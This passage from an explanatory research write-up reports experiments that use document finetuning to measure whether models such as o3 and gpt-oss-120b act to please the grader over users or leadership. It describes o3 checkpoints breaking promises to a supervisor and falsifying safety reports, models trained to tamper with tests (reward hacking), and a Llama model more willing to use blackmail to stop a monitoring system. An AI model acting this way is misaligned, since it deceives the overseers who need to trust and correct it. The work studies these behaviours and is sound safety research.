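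Other routes also remain, because when the documents show only the developer disagreeing with the grader, a model can still infer that users share the grader's preference and write comprehensions for them. It can likewise infer that the developer shares that preference when the documents show only users disagreeing. Documents in which users and the developer both disagree with the grader would block both inferences in the same model.

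### Models with a known target

Højmark and colleagues tested the contrastive gap on three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. They had trained one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, every version's gaps favoured the authority it had learned to please. For example, when the version trained to please graders chose between comprehensions and loops, its gap was 81 points in favour of graders over users.

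On three other sets of coding tasks, the version that pleased users had slightly negative average gaps against the grader. The researchers attribute this more to its training than to the measure, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the training moved the gap towards users on all four sets. The decomposition makes the result less puzzling, since a model can respond strongly to what users want and still respond more strongly to what the grader wants.

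This test checks whether the gap identifies the right authority in models with a deliberately exaggerated preference. The researchers caution that the small amount of training probably taught these models surface patterns, so the gap might work less well on preferences acquired gradually over a long training run.

### Promises to a supervisor

The main experiment used four checkpoints of o3, copies saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap between the grader and each of the other three authorities grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. The increase was clear on some sets and doubtful on others. For coding tasks that involved an ethical dilemma, for instance, the estimated probability that the gap between grader and users had grown was only 17%.

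The gaps between users, leadership and European law changed much less and stayed small. This shows only that the three had about equally strong effects on o3, not that o3 ignored them all.

The researchers then replaced coding style with a choice between honesty and finishing a task. The model needs a tool to finish the task, but a supervisor grants access only if the model promises never to use it. If the model uses the tool anyway, it breaks its promise. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, or the reverse.

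| Checkpoint | Promise broken: grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Promise broken: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each percentage comes from about 300 runs of a single trained copy. Five repetitions of a similar experiment on a smaller model gave rates within six percentage points of each other, but the copies shared most of their training documents. The late checkpoint also had a much larger gap than the early one in a second test, in which the model has to falsify safety reports to avoid bad consequences.

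A gap of 78 points narrows the possible range of the separate effects more than a gap near zero does. Suppose that learning that an authority prefers completion never makes a model keep more promises. The late checkpoint would then break its promise in at most 9% of runs if both authorities wanted honesty, so the grader's own effect when leadership wants honesty must be between 78 and 87 points. The same reasoning gives between 16 and 40 points for the early checkpoint. Sampling error aside, the grader's effect grew by at least 38 points, so a loss of leadership influence alone cannot explain the wider gap.

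### After training on cheating

Redwood Research, an AI-safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks where they could pass the tests by tampering with them. Both learned to do this, which is a form of reward hacking. Højmark and colleagues applied the same document training to these models and to the unmodified originals, and averaged the gaps between the grader and each of the other three authorities.

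| Model | Gap before reward-hacking training | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

These figures are for comprehensions on short Python tasks. The documents never mentioned the tricks the models had learned, so the researchers infer that the training taught the models to satisfy graders in general. Redwood had already judged that gpt-oss-120b adopted reward hacking more strongly than Kimi, which fits the difference between the rows.

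The two points for the original Kimi are hard to interpret. The documents described OpenAI's graders and leadership, and Kimi comes from another company, so it may have had no reason to care about either. Or it may have responded to all the authorities about equally. Training copies in which the authorities agree would distinguish the two explanations.

### Does the training change only the belief?

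Document training changes the policy under study, because a language model's beliefs are part of the weights that define its policy. An auditor who changes the name on a résumé, by contrast, leaves the screener unchanged. Document training can therefore identify the effect of a belief only if it changes that belief and nothing else that affects the action. The model must also act on the new belief, since it might be able to state a fact when tested without ever using it.

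The training clearly changed other things. In a separate test, the three versions of gpt-oss-120b with known targets sided with their target in 67% to 72% of cases before the training, but in only 37% to 46% afterwards. They still chose their target about three times as often as either of the other two authorities. The early o3 checkpoint broke far fewer promises after training on either set of documents than before. The researchers suspect that both sets made honesty more prominent by discussing it at length. They did not compare the original and retrained models on a wide range of unrelated tasks.

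Jose and Stastny (2026) give a further reason for caution in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained a Llama model on about 56,000 documents that portrayed reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws. The model adopted this view when asked directly and defended it in debates. The document training should have made later training on reward hacking less harmful, because the same message in a training prompt prevents models from becoming misaligned in other ways. But models trained on the documents ended up more misaligned than models that weren't. Even without the later training, the documents made the model misbehave more in a scenario where it could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a monitoring system.

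In another of their experiments, documents that linked reward hacking to ethical views the model had not already associated with it did have the expected effect on later training. They conclude that document training has less predictable results when it must override an existing association. A grader's preference about quotation marks is probably new to a model, but the idea that OpenAI's leadership values finishing a task above honesty probably contradicts much of what o3 had read about the company. This problem may therefore affect the promise experiment more than the ones on coding style.

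Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling real places and companies from invented ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on a narrow topic, including on synthetic documents, leaves a recognisable mark on a model's internal activity. Steps that reduce the mark also affect how firmly the model believes the false fact.

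If the training shifts the rate of comprehensions by the same amount in both copies, the gap does not change, because the shift cancels when we subtract one rate from the other. A bias in favour of the grader, for instance because its documents are more convincing, does change the gap, but it distorts a comparison between two checkpoints less if it affects both equally. The late o3 checkpoint found the documents less realistic than the early one did, but the drop was small for every authority. *Believe It or Not* (2025) also finds that realism has little influence on how well a model absorbs a belief, compared with how consistently and directly the documents support it.

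A more serious problem is that the model may not learn both beliefs equally well. The version of gpt-oss-120b that pleased leadership read documents in which European law prefers comprehensions and leadership prefers loops. When the researchers asked about leadership's preference, it was nearly always right, but it gave the correct answer about European law only 27% of the time. After reading only the documents on European law, it always answered that question correctly. The researchers conclude that the model had learned both preferences and that its loyalty to leadership interfered with its answers. In a repeat of the test, the model recalled both preferences in 18% of its answers and gave leadership's anyway, which fits this explanation. But in another 33% it swapped the two authorities' preferences, so it's doubtful that it held the intended belief. The decomposition requires both beliefs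 to have the values the experimenter tried to set.

The models also seldom considered both preferences while they worked. In four of the sets of coding tasks, the o3 checkpoints' written reasoning sometimes mentioned what the grader prefers but almost never what anyone else prefers. If a model considers only the grader's preference, nothing prevents belief transfer, and the model may use single quotes because it believes they are good style. The example from the promise experiment is more convincing, because the late checkpoint recalls that leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, notes that the grader will only run the tests, and breaks its promise. The researchers chose this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such reasoning occurs.

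The late checkpoint mentioned the documents more often than the early one, which could widen the gap even if graders' preferences influenced it no more. To rule this out, the researchers repeated the analysis on only the runs in which the model correctly recalled at least one authority's preference and confused none. The average gap still grew, with a probability of at least 99.7% for each of the grader's three opponents. But on ten of the 14 sets of tasks, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's runs, and those may be unusual in other ways.

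The models showed little sign of seeing through the documents. An automated search of about 80,000 runs, followed by a manual check of the most suspicious ones, found only one in which the model considered that its belief about the grader might be a trick. Such a search can only find doubts that a model writes down, and Højmark and colleagues are unsure whether the method will work on more capable models.

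Sutradhar and Roger instead trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, each with its fact in a special tag at the start of the prompt, so that the model would learn to believe whatever the tag contained. With training on up to 10,000 facts, the rate at which the model acted on new facts without crediting the prompt rose from 9% to 86% on simple questions. An auditor could then run all four combinations of grader and developer preferences, including the two in which they agree, without changing the policy's weights. So far, the model abandons these beliefs under pressure more easily than beliefs from separate document training, especially when they contradict something it knows well. Sutradhar and Roger also do not claim that the model believes tagged claims about its own situation, which would include claims about its grader.
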